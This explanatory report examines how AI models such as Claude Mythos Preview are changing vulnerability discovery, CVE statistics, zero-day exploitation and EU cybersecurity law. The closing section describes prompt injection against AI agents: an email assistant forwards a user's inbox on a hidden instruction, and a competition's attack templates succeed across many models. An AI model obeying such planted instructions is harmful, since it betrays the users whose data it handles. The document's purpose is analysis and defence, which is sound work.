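| *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* | First public evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE record appeared | About 4 a month at 13 large firms |
| Lbath and colleagues | Listing in CISA's catalogue on or before the day of the CVE record, among flaws listed within 90 days of it | 24 to 30% of each year's entries since 2022 |

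Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw on 2 September, attackers first use it on 5 September and the patch appears on 13 September. Google would count the flaw as a zero-day, but Mosk would count it as an n-day because the attack came after the disclosure. He would also count a flaw as an n-day if criminals had used it for months but the evidence became public a week after the CVE record was published.

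The trend also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack. It fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks came before the patch on average. A few flaws that attackers exploited long before the patch can pull the mean below zero. Lbath and colleagues measured the median time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing by CISA, which stayed between 2 and 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026. The biggest drop in Mandiant's figures happened before language models were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't explain it.

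### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Mosk, a user gives the model a program and a brief request, and it searches the code for likely flaws, tests them and reports what it finds, along with a working exploit. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network with no active defenders.

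Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The access was for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations joined on 2 June.

In a May update cited by Mosk, Anthropic claimed that its partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in one month. The partners had not yet disclosed most of them, so outsiders could not check the total. The evidence that the model's findings tend to be real is better. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed, though this doesn't verify the much larger number. Severity is harder to judge. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring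 data, found most of the AI-written reports he received in 2025 invalid. By October 2026 he described a high volume of good ones, but said that most of the flaws were low or medium severity.

Public records also show a surge. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Two thirds of the increase came from six CVE issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and the rise remained when they compared only the same issuers and the same types of flaw.

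AI is the obvious explanation, but few records name the tool that found the flaw. Records crediting an AI system rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, but still made up less than 3% of the total. The true share is presumably much larger, since only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder. The timing also fits, since AI agents could already find and confirm flaws in real software without human help in 2025, and 70% of the finder credits in 2026 went to people or groups with no earlier credit. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software increased 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for records from outside issuers, which suggests that code owners have gained the most so far.

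Their head start was short, because in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. In Anthropic's own comparison, it built complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview has also written browser exploits from public patches within hours. This is easier than the task behind RAND's 22-day figure, because a patch shows where the flaw was.

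### Comparing firms with and without Mythos

CVE disclosures were also rising elsewhere, so a rise alone doesn't show what access to Mythos caused. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* tries to isolate the effect using difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in disclosures at firms without access from the change at firms with it. The result is valid only if disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate in both groups without Glasswing.

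The firms with access to Mythos are the twelve launch partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and many smaller makers of routers and cameras. Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of these firms could join later. A second comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. Some of them may have received Mythos in the June expansion, so Mosk ends that comparison in May.

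From October 2025 to September 2026, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The two groups' trends did not clearly differ before access began, and a placebo test with the launch date set a year earlier found no effect. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were probably not just clearing a backlog of old reports.

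The estimated rise in disclosures is smaller, at about 40%, when Glasswing members are compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, which resemble them more closely. This estimate covers only the first two months. It would understate the effect if any of the 26 were among the more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic gave access to at the launch but did not name.

Access to Mythos also probably does not account for the whole 120%. Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and Chinese firms could not use it either. When Mosk allows for a separate change at the Glasswing firms starting in February, the estimated effect of Mythos access falls to about 63%. This estimate may be too low, because the February change also includes any effect of Mythos in March, when some partners were already using it.

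Data on who found the extra flaws raise a similar doubt. An average Glasswing firm published about 4 internally found vulnerabilities a month before it had access to Mythos and 32 afterwards, which is strong evidence that the firms' own teams got better at finding them. But reports from outside researchers, who didn't have Mythos, also rose, from about 18 to 54 a month. That increase accounts for about 42% of the rise in the firms' disclosures, and the increase in internal finds for about a third. The rest have no named finder. Most of the extra outside reports came from people who weren't credited with any vulnerabilities in 2024, which suggests that public AI tools and new searchers contributed a good deal.

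The established researchers mostly moved to other vendors' code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding a vulnerability in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Some of the decline may have started before the launch. If the shift is real, vendors that didn't have the model received part of the benefit.

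### Did attackers lose any zero-days?

Before the launch, attackers were already exploiting about 1.2% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities when the firms disclosed them. After the launch, this share fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not detectably change relative to the non-Chinese firms, so the fall in the share does not show that attackers lost most of their zero-days. Mosk does not estimate the change in number relative to the Chinese firms, because too few of their exploited vulnerabilities appear in the data.

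The share of disclosed vulnerabilities that were zero-days, meaning attackers were already using them, can fall just because total disclosures grow. Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 vulnerabilities, 12 of them zero-days. The next year it finds many more flaws and discloses 2,200, again including 12 zero-days. The share has fallen from 1.2% to about 0.55%, a drop of 55%, although the number of zero-days hasn't changed. In general, if the number of zero-days stays the same and disclosures multiply by g, the share falls by 1 − 1/g.

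| Rise in the Glasswing firms' disclosures | g | Fall in the zero-day share from this alone | Fall that the paper estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to May, the comparison with non-Chinese firms | at least 1.67 | at least 40% | about 60% |
| Main estimate, relative to Chinese firms | 2.2 | 55% | about 70% |
| Alternative estimate, relative to Chinese firms | 3.1 | 68% | about 70% |

The main estimate weights every firm's proportional growth equally, while the alternative gives more weight to firms with many vulnerabilities, such as Microsoft and Google. The alternative arguably matches the exploitation data better, because most of the vulnerabilities in that data come from those firms. Under either estimate, most of the 70% follows arithmetically from the growth in disclosures. The match is only approximate because the zero-day estimate covers flaws published up to June, and disclosures had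 risen less in April and May than they did later.

The remaining gap between the 70% fall and the 55% that more disclosures would produce is too small to interpret. The standard error on the 70% figure is so large that the data fit any true fall of about 12% or more. In the main window, attackers exploited only eight Chinese vulnerabilities within three months of publication, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. A short window also misses most attacks on Chinese products, because evidence of exploitation takes a median of 175 days to appear for them, while for Glasswing products it typically appears on the day of publication.

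The data also don't establish that the count was unchanged. The best estimate is that zero-days at Glasswing firms fell by about 29% relative to the non-Chinese firms, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 73% to a rise of 84%, which is compatible with either a real benefit or a real increase in attacks.

Mosk recognises most of this. He attributes the lower probability to dilution and calls the evidence suggestive. He also gives a reason to expect dilution. Vendors often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas scans find flaws by examining the code itself. Adding thousands of flaws found by scanning to the records therefore lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically.

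He nevertheless goes further and concludes that access let defenders remove flaws before attackers used them. This is true in the narrow sense that there is no sign of attackers using the extra flaws. But if attackers would never have found those flaws, fixing them made little difference to anyone's safety. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September 2026, so any benefit should appear later.

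Zero-days as a share of all CVEs can be a misleading measure. Google's figure of about 8 zero-days a month, divided by the average monthly CVE count for 2025, gives roughly 0.20%. Dividing its later figure of about 11 by the average for 2026 gives roughly 0.12%. The periods may not match exactly, but the share falls by about 40% even though attackers used more zero-days. For someone running a hospital's servers, the number of zero-days matters more than their share of CVEs.

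### Will the supply run out?

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI tools have gone through existing code. Others think fixing flaws one by one will never catch up. Geer and Spring disagree over the same question, whether vulnerabilities are scarce, but the answer now also depends on how fast programmers add new ones.

Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a product, and people find 10% of the hidden flaws each year. The number of hidden flaws settles at 1,000, because 10% of 1,000 is the 100 that programmers add. If a new tool then lets people find 30% a year, they find 300 in the first year, 240 in the second and 198 in the third. Eventually disclosures return to 100 a year, and the number of hidden flaws settles at about 333, a third of the original number.

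If programmers start adding 300 flaws a year at the same time, perhaps because AI helps them write more code, people find 300 in the first year and in every later year, and the stock stays at 1,000. In both cases the average flaw stays hidden for about three years instead of ten. Faster discovery shortens the life of each flaw, but attackers can still have as many to choose from as before. The current surge in discoveries is less than a year old, which is too early to tell the two cases apart because both produce the same number of discoveries in the first year.

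Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software, and another that found a decline in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, after years of audits. In a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability.

The 2026 records show no sign so far that old flaws are running out. Among flaws of known age, reports of high- or critical-severity bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues treat this as evidence against forecasts that old flaws will soon run out. It is weak evidence, because a tool that was using up a large backlog would also find many old flaws at first. The later trend will be more informative, because the share of old flaws among reports should fall if the backlog is running out, though in 2026 it rose by 6 to 9 percentage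 points.

Better tools can also uncover more vulnerabilities in existing code. Böhme and Falk's law of rising costs holds only while the search method stays the same, so a new method may find hundreds more flaws in a product where the old one had nearly stopped finding any. Lbath and colleagues describe a scenario in which findings peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months, based partly on what happened after earlier waves of fuzzing and auditing. A succession of better models could delay that decline for years.

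A vendor could separate these explanations by running the same tool, with the same budget, on the same code every few months and fixing what it finds. If the tool found fewer flaws each time, that would show it was running out of flaws it could detect. The vendor could then run a newer tool on the repaired code to see how many flaws the first one missed, and run both on recent code to measure how many new flaws programmers are adding. CVE totals can't separate the explanations because they don't account for how much effort went into searching.

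The records would also be more useful if they gave the date each flaw entered the code and named the tool that found it. Researchers know the date for most Linux kernel records but for only 2 to 3% of the others.

Independent searches of the same program could give a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40, or 200. If only 4 overlap, the estimate is 2,000. Spring's objections to this method still apply. Two AI tools with similar training may favour the same easy flaws, which would make the estimate too low. A rising overlap between quite different tools would still support the view that the supply is running out, and collisions like the one in PHP would become more common.

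None of this would show directly whether attackers are running short of zero-days. To measure that, researchers need the number of exploited zero-days over several years, with a record of how defenders detected each one. The Glasswing firms have about four a month. If the cases are independent, researchers would need about six months of data from before a fall of one half, and the same from after it, to distinguish the fall from chance. For a fall of one fifth, they would need almost four years of data from each period.

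## What can rules, standards and reviews prevent?

Rules can prevent flaws that nobody has found, mainly by banning the kind of code that produces them. Google has used this approach to cut reported memory errors in Android by more than 80% since 2019. Process rules, such as a duty to review and test, probably help too, but the evidence is much weaker. Many of the duties in current law apply only after somebody has found a flaw.

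Prevention also affects whether hidden flaws will ever run out, because rules can reduce how many flaws programmers add each year, even if nobody can list them.

### Four things a requirement can name

A requirement can name a particular flaw, a class of flaws, a process or an outcome. In the earlier example of an invented document server, a new function opened images without checking their size. Suppose this let an oversized image overwrite the memory next to the space set aside for it.

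| What the requirement names | Example | What an inspector can check | Effect on the image flaw before anyone found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known flaw | Install the patch for a given CVE | The version number | None |
| A class of flaws | Write new code in a memory-safe language | The source code | The oversized image would have crashed the program at worst |
| A process | Review and test every release | Records of the reviews and tests | A reviewer might have noticed the missing check |
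| An outcome | Pay for the harm your product's flaws cause | Very little until harm occurs | The vendor would have had more reason to look for it |

Rules that cover more are usually harder to check. An inspector can quickly confirm that a hospital has installed a patch, which fixes only one flaw, but nobody can confirm in advance that an organization has met a duty to be secure, which covers every flaw. Class rules, such as a requirement to use certain programming languages, largely avoid this trade-off because an inspector can see which language the programmers used and the rule still covers unknown flaws.

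### Removing a class of flaws

Programs written in C and C++, the traditional languages for operating systems, can write past the end of a block of memory or keep using the block after releasing it. Attackers can often use these errors to take control of the machine.

Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them. Its compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, tracks which part of the program owns each block of memory and rejects code that could use a block after its release. Some errors depend on input that arrives only when the program runs, such as a request for the 500th item in a list of 20. The program checks the requested number and stops if it is out of range.

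The compiler rejects every program it cannot show to be safe, so it can prevent errors without anyone knowing where they would have been. Some of the rejected programs are harmless, and the programmer has to rewrite them. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because the compiler doesn't have to be right about every program.

Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024). Their number also fell, so the smaller share was not just the result of people finding more flaws of other kinds. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 (The Hacker News, 2025), and Google projected 36 for 2024 based on the 27 known by September. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time.

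The same figures imply that flaws Rust doesn't address became more numerous, even as the total roughly halved. If the 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 were 76% of Android's total, it had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds that year. If the 36 in 2024 were 24%, it had about 114 of other kinds. Perhaps this number rose because Android grew or because researchers turned their attention to those flaws.

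### Why changing only new code works

The number of memory errors in Android fell even though Google did not rewrite most of the old code and the majority of the code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. This happened because most of the vulnerabilities people find are in new or recently changed code. Google models the lifetimes of vulnerabilities as exponential decay. With the 2.5-year average lifetime used in its simulation, 100 flaws in a piece of code would shrink to about 37 after 2.5 years and 14 after five, as people find and fix them. Five-year-old code would then have about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, or 3.4 times fewer with the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software.

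In the simulation, the codebase doubles every six years and developers take ten years to move new work to safe languages. Memory errors fall even while the amount of unsafe code is still growing, because that code is getting older on average.

However, researchers can measure lifetimes only for flaws that have been found, so old code may have more flaws than the curve implies. This is a practical concern because, according to reports from 2026, AI tools have been finding many more serious bugs that are at least ten years old. These findings weaken the argument for leaving old code alone, particularly the parts that read data from untrusted sources, though they are not a reason to avoid writing new code in Rust.

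The decline also has more than one possible cause. Google notes that it was improving the safety of its C and C++ code over the same years, which may explain why the results were better than the simulation predicted. Comparing Rust with C and C++ within Android better isolates Rust's effect. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In about 5 million lines of Rust, the team had found one, or 0.2 per million lines, and fixed it before release.

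The Rust figure rests on a single flaw, and the code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. Even with five more undiscovered flaws, the density would be 1.2 per million lines, about 800 times lower than for C and C++. Differences in age and scrutiny could explain part of that gap, but hardly most of it.

The single Rust flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images, and could have let a program write past the end of a block of memory. It was in code marked "unsafe", which Rust programmers use for operations the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Android's memory allocator puts guard pages, which no program may touch, around certain blocks, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of giving an attacker control. Guard pages work against overflows nobody has found, and they are useful wherever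 a class rule has exceptions.

A class rule can only cover mistakes that someone can define precisely. Sistany gives an example of a mistake that such a rule would miss, a misplaced trust boundary, where one service accepts instructions from another service it should not trust. A program with this flaw can let an intruder in even if it has no memory errors and has been formally verified against a specification that contains the same mistake.

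### What a process rule can achieve

A rule can require people to look for a mistake even when nobody can define it precisely enough to ban it. The best-known framework for this is the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Version 1.1, published in 2022, recommends four groups of practices for software producers: preparing staff and tools, protecting code from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities that remain after release. The third group includes design reviews, code reviews, testing and secure default settings.

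One of the framework's stated aims is to limit the damage from flaws that the producer has not detected. Under the framework, producers should also look for the root cause of each vulnerability they learn about. In this way, a process can lead to a class rule. A vendor that finds the missing size check in its image function can search for the same mistake elsewhere and adopt tools that prevent it.

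A process rule's effectiveness depends on how well people do the work they record. An assessor can confirm that a second programmer approved a change, but not that the programmer read it carefully. Böhme's account of the fuzzer for medical devices shows a related problem. The certification process required fuzzing but didn't specify how much was enough.

Good evidence that compliance reduces breaches is scarce. The UK government says that organisations with its Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls, which include firewalls, prompt updates and limits on user accounts, probably account for some of the difference. But organisations that seek a certificate are also likely to have more careful managers and better staff, so they might have made fewer claims even without the scheme.

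Sistany cites a finding by the security firm Qualys that between 60% and 70% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities were still open after seven days, almost regardless of how mature an organisation's security programme was. The finding concerns customers installing patches, so it offers little evidence about whether vendors' reviews keep flaws out of new code. It does suggest that an organisation can have a well-documented process and still be slow to fix flaws.

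A better test would compare similar organisations when only some of them become subject to a rule. The Cyber Resilience Act will allow such a comparison in December 2027, because it excludes some products, such as medical devices and cars, that have their own EU rules. The number of CVEs could be a misleading measure, because the Act requires manufacturers to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix, so compliance could increase the number even if products became safer. Running the same search tool on product versions released before and after the deadline would be more informative.

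### What a certificate certifies

Certification adds an outside examiner. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, a laboratory evaluates a product against its vendor's written security claims. The evaluators also judge how capable an attacker would have to be to break the product, by scoring the effort each possible attack would take, including time and expertise.

Evaluators may find real vulnerabilities in a product and still recommend certifying it. Sistany explains that under the scheme, a flaw is "residual" if only an attacker above the certified level could exploit it, and the vendor can sell the product with the flaw in it. This is reasonable as long as the estimate of the attacker's effort is right, but AI tools reduce the time and expertise an attack takes. Sistany points out that certification bodies reopen a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires,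 but not when attacks become easier.

Evaluators can also miss a flaw. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues showed that a software library on security chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys. The library generated the secret prime numbers behind each key in a narrow pattern, so an attacker could feasibly compute a private key from the public one. Chips with the library held Common Criteria certificates, and Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with these chips.

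A memory-safe language would not have prevented this flaw, because the library did exactly what its programmers intended. A rule requiring independent mathematicians to examine how the library chose its primes might have prevented it. The certificate was worth paying for because it showed that competent people had tested the chip against many known attacks, but it could not show that they had thought of every attack.

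Smartcards are also on the Cyber Resilience Act's short list of critical products. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Commission may require products on that list to obtain a European cybersecurity certificate once a suitable scheme is available.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Act requires an outcome, "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", and bans selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Most of its other requirements concern processes and general design. Its essential requirements do not include using a memory-safe language, the best-supported preventive measure, so the law leaves that decision to each manufacturer's risk assessment and to technical standards.

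| Duty | Applies from | What it does about a flaw nobody has found |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks during design; check third-party components | 11 December 2027 | May keep it out |
| Test and review security regularly | 11 December 2027 | May find it, before or after sale |
| Limit attack surfaces; make exploitation harder | 11 December 2027 | Reduces the chance that an attacker can reach or use it |
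| Sell no product with known exploitable vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 | Nothing until the manufacturer learns of it |
| List software components; accept reports; issue updates | 11 December 2027 | Prepares the manufacturer to fix it |
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities | 11 September 2026 | Nothing until an attacker uses it and the manufacturer finds out |

The requirements in the first three rows are preventive in the ordinary sense, while those in the last two are based on the assumption that flaws will be found after sale. The ban on known vulnerabilities falls in between. It works only together with the duty to test, because without that duty a manufacturer could comply by not looking for vulnerabilities.

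From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will bar manufacturers from putting a product on the market if they know it has an exploitable vulnerability, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Sistany argues that no law that applies to vendors governs the decision to ship a product with a particular known flaw, but this understates the Act. Manufacturers must also document the vulnerabilities they become aware of. According to the text reprinted on cyberresilienceact.eu, a market surveillance authority can demand the documents needed to prove that a product complies.

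Manufacturers still have plenty of room to avoid the ban. The Act defines a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", and the manufacturer both makes that judgement first and keeps the records. Sistany's more general point therefore still holds. An authority can enforce a duty based on what a company knows only if it has an independent way to find that out.

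The rules on support show that the legislators expected flaws to surface late. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. The support period should be longer if people are likely to use the product for longer. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. A product supported only for the minimum period could still lose support before a hidden flaw becomes public, since the zero-days in RAND's sample stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after someone found them.

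The duty to report continues after support ends, but the duty to fix vulnerabilities does not, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for exploited flaws, but they must report one if they learn of it from a customer complaint or a news story. Mondaq says the Commission's guidance counts a manufacturer as aware once it is reasonably certain after an initial assessment, which it must carry out as soon as possible.

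Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the steps after the early warning and the fuller notification. The manufacturer must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. All reports go through a single online platform, and the national incident response team that receives one passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. Those teams can then warn organisations that have not yet been attacked, which may help them even though it is too late for the first victim.

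Sharing a report can be dangerous because it may describe a flaw that has no patch. For security reasons, the national team may delay passing on a report in exceptional cases. The platform does not yet accept voluntary reports of near misses or unexploited vulnerabilities, although these would be the most useful for preventing attacks.

The Act's reporting duty covers products already on the market in December 2027, but its essential requirements apply to them only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. A hospital that keeps an old server program for another decade may therefore never run a version that had to meet those requirements.

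### Cybersecurity duties in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, to resist outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. The article names several classes of attack, including data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples in the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them.

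Naming a class of vulnerability in a law does not eliminate it. The Android team had a compiler that could reject unsafe code, but developers have no comparable tool that prevents them from producing a model vulnerable to adversarial examples. Article 15 therefore works more like a process rule. A developer can take every appropriate measure and still release a model that someone later fools.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already in use by its date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though separate rules apply to public authorities.

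The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model adversarially, by having people try to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents. Reporting is needed because testing and protection won't prevent every incident.

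National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not delay these duties. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. A developer of one of the largest models already has a legal duty to secure it, while a company that builds a recruitment tool on that model has more than a year before Article 15 applies.

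### Liability and procurement

Liability rules and purchasing terms can affect unknown flaws without describing them, because they change what a flaw costs the vendor. Suppose a vendor could rewrite its image reader in a safer language for €2 million, which would spare its customers an expected €5 million in losses. If the customers bear all the losses, the vendor saves money by doing nothing. If a court would make the vendor pay half, the rewrite would save it an expected €2.5 million in damages, which is more than the rewrite costs. The legislature doesn't have to know that image readers are dangerous, because liability gives the vendor, which knows its own code best, a reason to use that knowledge.

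The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves some way in this direction. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Sistany observes that a vendor's record of a flaw it chose not to fix would be unusually good evidence in such a case.

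The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability for a defect if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it while the product was under the manufacturer's control, though member states may limit this defence. The test is whether the defect was discoverable, so a vendor cannot rely on its own ignorance. As AI tools make more flaws discoverable at low cost, the defence should cover fewer of them, although courts have yet to decide how much searching they expect.

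The directive also leaves out much of the damage from intrusions. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use professionally, so the law firm in the invented example could not use it to recover the cost of its stolen files. Where liability applies, the claimant may struggle to show which flaw the intruder used, and the vendor may reply that the customer should have installed a patch. Liability could also discourage testing if vendors think the flaws they record will be used against them, although the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to test should offset some of this.

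Procurement can work faster, since a large buyer can set conditions before any harm occurs. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, EU member states must consider the Act's essential requirements when they buy products, including the manufacturer's ability to handle vulnerabilities. In the United States, a June 2026 directive on patch deadlines also requires federal agencies to review their contracts, which could lead them to place similar demands on their suppliers.

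Sistany proposes that buyers ask for a product's release coverage, the number of vulnerabilities the vendor fixed before release divided by the number it had identified. A vendor that identified 200 flaws and fixed 150 has coverage of 75%. If it had searched less, identified only 100 and fixed 90, its coverage would be 90%, even though it would have fixed 60 fewer flaws. Sistany therefore wants vendors to report the scope of their scans alongside the ratio. The ratio would still describe only known flaws, and a buyer who cares about unknown ones would learn more by asking which classes of error the vendor's tools rule out.

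### Cost, checklists and slow revision

Android's experience suggests that preventive rules do not always make software slower and more expensive to produce, which is the usual objection to them. Vander Stoep reports that code review takes about 25% less time for Rust changes than for C++ changes, and that developers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These figures come from Google, which could afford to train its engineers and build tools to connect the two languages. A small vendor with twenty-year-old code and no Rust programmers would face higher costs at first.

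Paperwork is a more general burden, and it is heaviest for small firms. The Cyber Resilience Act does not fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline, and it exempts open-source stewards (the organisations that support open-source projects) from all its fines. These exemptions are sensible, but they reduce the law's pressure on the people who maintain some very widely used code.

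Checklist behaviour is harder to fix. Sistany notes that outsiders can judge a company's records of its decisions more easily than the safety of its products. A company under pressure can therefore spend money on better records of why it postponed a fix, and satisfy an auditor without removing the flaw. Class rules are less prone to this because a compiler rejects code that breaks them, whatever justification the company has written. A company can still get around them by marking too much code as unsafe, so an inspector should check how much code is marked this way and who reviewed it.

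Finally, laws change more slowly than attacks. The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, its main requirements apply from December 2027, and the Commission's first evaluation is due by December 2030. Claude Mythos Preview appeared about halfway between the first two dates. Delays also affected the AI Act, whose high-risk duties were postponed because the technical standards meant to explain them were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the new dates give the standards committee time to publish them. Legal 500 notes that the dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

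Legislators can partly avoid this problem by writing broad duties and leaving the details to standards. A duty to provide an appropriate level of security does not go out of date, but until the standards exist, neither manufacturers nor inspectors can be sure what satisfies it. Certification bodies could act sooner. Sistany suggests that they record how much time and expertise they assumed an attacker would need, and schedule a review of that assumption. They could then reassess a smartcard certified in 2024 because attacks had come to require less time or expertise, even if nobody had changed the card or found a flaw in it.

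## Can weaknesses in an AI model be found and fixed like software flaws?

People find weaknesses in an AI model much as they find software flaws, by attacking it and reporting what works. Fixing them is harder because a developer usually can't remove the cause of a jailbreak or a prompt injection, and can only make inputs of that kind less likely to work. These partial fixes have still made the best-defended models much harder to attack. A proof published in 2026 doesn't show that some prompt will always get past a model's defenses, though many people think it does.

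### Two repairs compared

A function in the invented document server opened images without checking their size, and a programmer can fix it by adding the check. The invented email assistant forwarded a user's inbox because of a hidden instruction in a stranger's message. Suppose its developer gathers thousands of similar messages and trains the model further until it ignores them.

| | Missing size check | Email assistant |
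|---|---|---|
| Does the fault have a location? | Yes, one function | No, the behaviour comes from numbers throughout the model |
| Can someone check the fix? | Yes, by testing it or proving that it covers every size | Only by trying many attacks |
| Does the fix cover variants? | Yes, every oversized image | Some of them |
| Does the fix harm other behaviour? | Rarely | It may, for example if the assistant starts to ignore instructions the user wanted it to follow |
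| Is there a shared catalogue? | Yes, CVE | Only for types of attack |

The assistant's weakness isn't in any one place, because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as one stretch of text and has to work out which parts to obey. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* attributes the persistence of prompt injection to this difficulty. Software repairs are not always as simple as the size check either, since a design flaw can run through a whole program and some patches leave part of the vulnerability in place.

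Retesting a model is also less conclusive than retesting a program. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. When the researchers repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks, many failed even against the model they had originally fooled. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If an attack works half the time, a single failure after retraining is weak evidence of a fix. If the attack still worked that often, ten failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 cases, but they would show only that this exact text had stopped working.

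Blocking one attack text may leave others that still work. In the competition, 63 nearly identical attacks based on one template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A developer who blocked one of them could not be sure that the model had learned to recognise the rest.

This also makes a catalogue hard to keep. A CVE record describes one flaw in one product, but it is unclear whether two jailbreaks that differ by a sentence are one flaw or two. Existing lists therefore name types of attack. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language models, and NIST has a taxonomy with a code for each class of attack. A developer can learn from such a list what to worry about, but not whether a particular model has a particular weakness.

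### A proof about guardrails

Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls meant to stop an AI system from producing forbidden output. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) claims to prove that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, which announced in June 2026 that, whatever rules an AI system has, some prompt can get around them.

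The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel's theorem shows that no consistent, finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Chaitin's version concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a program that prints a million random letters has to contain them, so it is about as long as the text itself.

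Vassilev's argument for an ideal system, which accepts prompts of any length, goes as follows:

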